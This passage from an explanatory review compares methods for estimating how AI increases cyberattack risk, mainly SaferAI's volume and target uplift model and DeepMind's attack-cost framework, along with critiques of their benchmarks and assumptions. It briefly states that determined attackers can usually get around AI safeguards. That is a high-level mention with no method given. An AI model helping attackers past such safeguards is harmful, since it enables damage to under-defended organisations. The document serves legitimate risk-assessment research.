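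The victim's defences are also less clear than a single maturity level suggests. The scenario describes a company that generally implements the fundamentals well, but the team repeatedly justifies its probabilities by citing poor security at small and medium-sized companies, such as networks with no internal barriers and too few staff to respond to alerts. An estimator who took the description literally might give quite different numbers from one who pictured a typical company.

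### Volume uplift

Volume uplift is the AI-driven rise in the total number of attacks. SaferAI defines it as:

$$\text{Volume uplift}=\frac{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{(AI)}}\times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{(AI)}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{(baseline)}}\times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{(baseline)}}}$$

*N*<sub>attempts</sub> is the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, and *N*<sub>actors</sub> is the number of attackers, counting a criminal group as one. The label "AI" marks values when attackers use AI, and "baseline" marks values when they don't. A result of 2 means twice as many attacks. The formula doesn't account for whether the attacks succeed, which the team's efficacy uplift covers separately.

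The largest volume uplifts were for phishing by amateurs and data theft by very small groups, which fits the idea that cheap AI mostly adds attacks by less capable people. But across all nine scenarios, the team found no consistent link between attackers' skill and how much AI increased the total risk.

The human experts disagreed about how far AI would increase the number of ransomware attacks. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining the business, since one ransomware organisation asked its partners for a one-bitcoin deposit and victims need to believe a group's threats. Others expected new groups to start up on their own using old, freely available ransomware. Experts also questioned whether existing groups would want to attack more often, since that could attract attention.

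SaferAI assumed that attackers would not run short of vulnerable companies, because there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms and many patch late. In its model, the groups' working time limits the number of attacks. This is reasonable for ten groups making 200 attempts a year. But if AI removed most of the work, the supply of vulnerable firms could become the limit, and the model has no input for it. The model's estimate for getting in also assumes that the attackers have already found a company with a suitable flaw.

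### Target uplift

Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets people who attack small victims take on larger, better-defended ones. SaferAI says there is no simple equation for it, partly because some of these attacks don't happen at all today. Its example is beginners attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, where the baseline would be zero attackers and zero attempts. A ratio is useless in that case, and any figure for the number of attackers with AI would be a guess.

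The team therefore compared the number of attackers and successful attacks a year for small and large targets, using two pairs of scenarios. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of target uplift. AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller companies but barely changed the number attacking large ones. Successful attacks rose a lot against smaller companies and modestly against large ones.

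This is roughly what Murphy and Stone would predict, but it is weak support for them, because the large-company estimates came only from Claude and oddly implied that October 2025 AI would make ransomware attacks on those companies less damaging overall. Claude's stated reason was that the tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the very high values, which alone can lower an average. Some of the difference between small and large companies may therefore come from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

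The infrastructure results were more mixed. The smaller target is a regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers and annual revenue of $1 billion to $2 billion. The larger has 7 million to 9 million customers and annual revenue of $20 billion to $25 billion. As AI improved, the number of attackers rose more for the larger company than for the smaller one, especially between the October 2025 and saturated AI levels. This could be target uplift, but successful attacks increased less against the larger company, perhaps because its stronger defences stopped many of the additional attempts.

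The paper graphs the average results, with shading for the middle half of the simulated values, but its text gives only the directions of the results and no numbers. The team concludes that target uplift needs more direct modelling.

Even precise numbers would be weak evidence about small businesses, because the "small" target has more than a billion dollars in revenue. SaferAI describes companies like it as "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality". In both pairs, the larger target is also better defended, so the comparison can't separate the effect of defences from the effect of size. That would require comparing two companies of the same size with different security.

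### Where AI lowers attackers' costs

Google DeepMind's framework looks at what each stage of an attack costs the attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse" in stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, and compare this to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

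Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack to analyse. They used breach records and expert estimates to identify the bottlenecks, which are the stages that attackers find hardest or most expensive. Evaluators test an AI on those stages and record how long it takes compared with a person or existing tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The last measure is especially relevant to weakly defended organisations.

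In early tests, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. That result is now mostly of historical interest because of how later models have performed on AISI's ranges.

This framework accounts for defences through its tests, which are supposed to include realistic networks and security controls. The benchmark also weights attack techniques by how common they are in practice. These weights reflect real defences indirectly, because attackers presumably prefer techniques that work on their chosen victims. But like counts of past attacks, the weights could mislead if the cost collapse happens. They also measure only how often attackers use a technique, and organisations may differ greatly in how prepared they are for it.

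### Whether attackers adopt AI

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that capability scores leave out whether attackers adopt a capability and how much damage follows. DeepMind's cost measures address part of this objection, because attackers have a reason to adopt a tool that lowers their costs. SaferAI goes further by estimating the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage to victims.

SaferAI's model assumes that all the attackers in a scenario have unrestricted access to AI and use it fully. It estimates how many new attackers would join, but not how many existing ones would ignore AI or have their requests refused. The team left out safeguards because determined attackers could usually get around them, and says a future version could include the chance of gaining access.

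The estimated number of attackers also depends on a benchmark score. If AI scores higher on BountyBench, the estimators are supposed to predict how many more criminals will attack, although the benchmark contains no information about criminals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism therefore still applies, but readers can now see which assumption it applies to and dispute the estimate.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider defences mainly for their effect on whether attackers find a capability useful. They don't estimate how the harm from a capability would differ between a well-defended company and a neglected one. SaferAI's paired scenarios come closer to that comparison than DeepMind's technique weights do.

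### Weak points in the estimates

The human experts' answers show how difficult the questions were. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's online post about the project, argued that it would be better to show experts everything an AI can do and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

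SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from. It accepted that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit, and said it would like to try both methods. The critic's point matters when targets differ, because an expert asked about total damage can account for victims that no scenario describes, but readers can't check how the expert did so.

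Respondents to GovAI's survey about computer worms estimated overall outcomes if the ability to build the necessary exploits were widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce the risk.

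SaferAI's benchmarks are also a poor match for its targets. BountyBench uses real flaws, but many are in tools for building AI applications, which a logistics company with 100 employees may never have installed. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which the amateur phishing scenario depends on. In the post's discussion, SaferAI said its reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and that it was working on adding cyber ranges and reports of real incidents. Ranges would test longer attacks, but SaferAI would still need to connect the results to the companies in its scenarios.

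Converting a benchmark score into an AI capability level also loses information. The risk model assumes that an AI able to solve one task can also solve every easier one. The coding agent behind the October 2025 score solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 by difficulty, but the team's method treated it as able to solve the first 14 and nothing harder. The risk model therefore assumed that an attacker using the agent would lack the skill tested by task 41, even though the agent had solved that task.

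The baselines are also getting old. Many of the statistics behind them cover the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. Ransom payments can change a lot from year to year, and one survey the team used reported that the average had halved in a year. The Frontier Model Forum warns that new flaws keep appearing while others get fixed, and that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice. A baseline without AI also can't show what a new model adds to the models attackers already have.

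SaferAI's model also keeps defences fixed while attackers improve, because the team thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The critic objected that companies losing a lot of money would improve their security, that the easiest targets have already been exploited, and that the number of attacks could rise sharply if they became very profitable. SaferAI agreed that the model's biggest drawback was probably that it is static. It also said that treating the inputs as independent was a limitation, and that modelling the links between them would mean asking experts for more estimates.

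The assumption that defences stay fixed is probably more accurate for a neglected small firm, which may take years to improve, than for a large electricity company with its own security team. If so, the model would overstate future risk more for the electricity company than for the small firm.

### Estimates for a whole population of targets

SaferAI's paper estimates each scenario separately, and the team says that covering much more of global cyber risk would require many more models. The paper doesn't estimate how many organisations have each level of security or provide an uplift figure weighted by a measured target population.

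The team uses some population data, such as a figure that 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. But it uses this to support a single 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, instead of separate estimates for companies with and without the protection. The single estimate averages over companies that may differ a great deal, and readers can't recalculate it for a population in which the protection is more common.

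*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, another GovAI publication, argues for such totals because cybercrime does most of its harm through many separate incidents, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers may cover. The code requires developers to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could include AI helping to scale up many smaller attacks. California's law, by contrast, counts only the damage from a single incident. The publication leaves to future research the overall effect of AI defences on potential victims, including under-resourced government agencies and organisations in developing countries.
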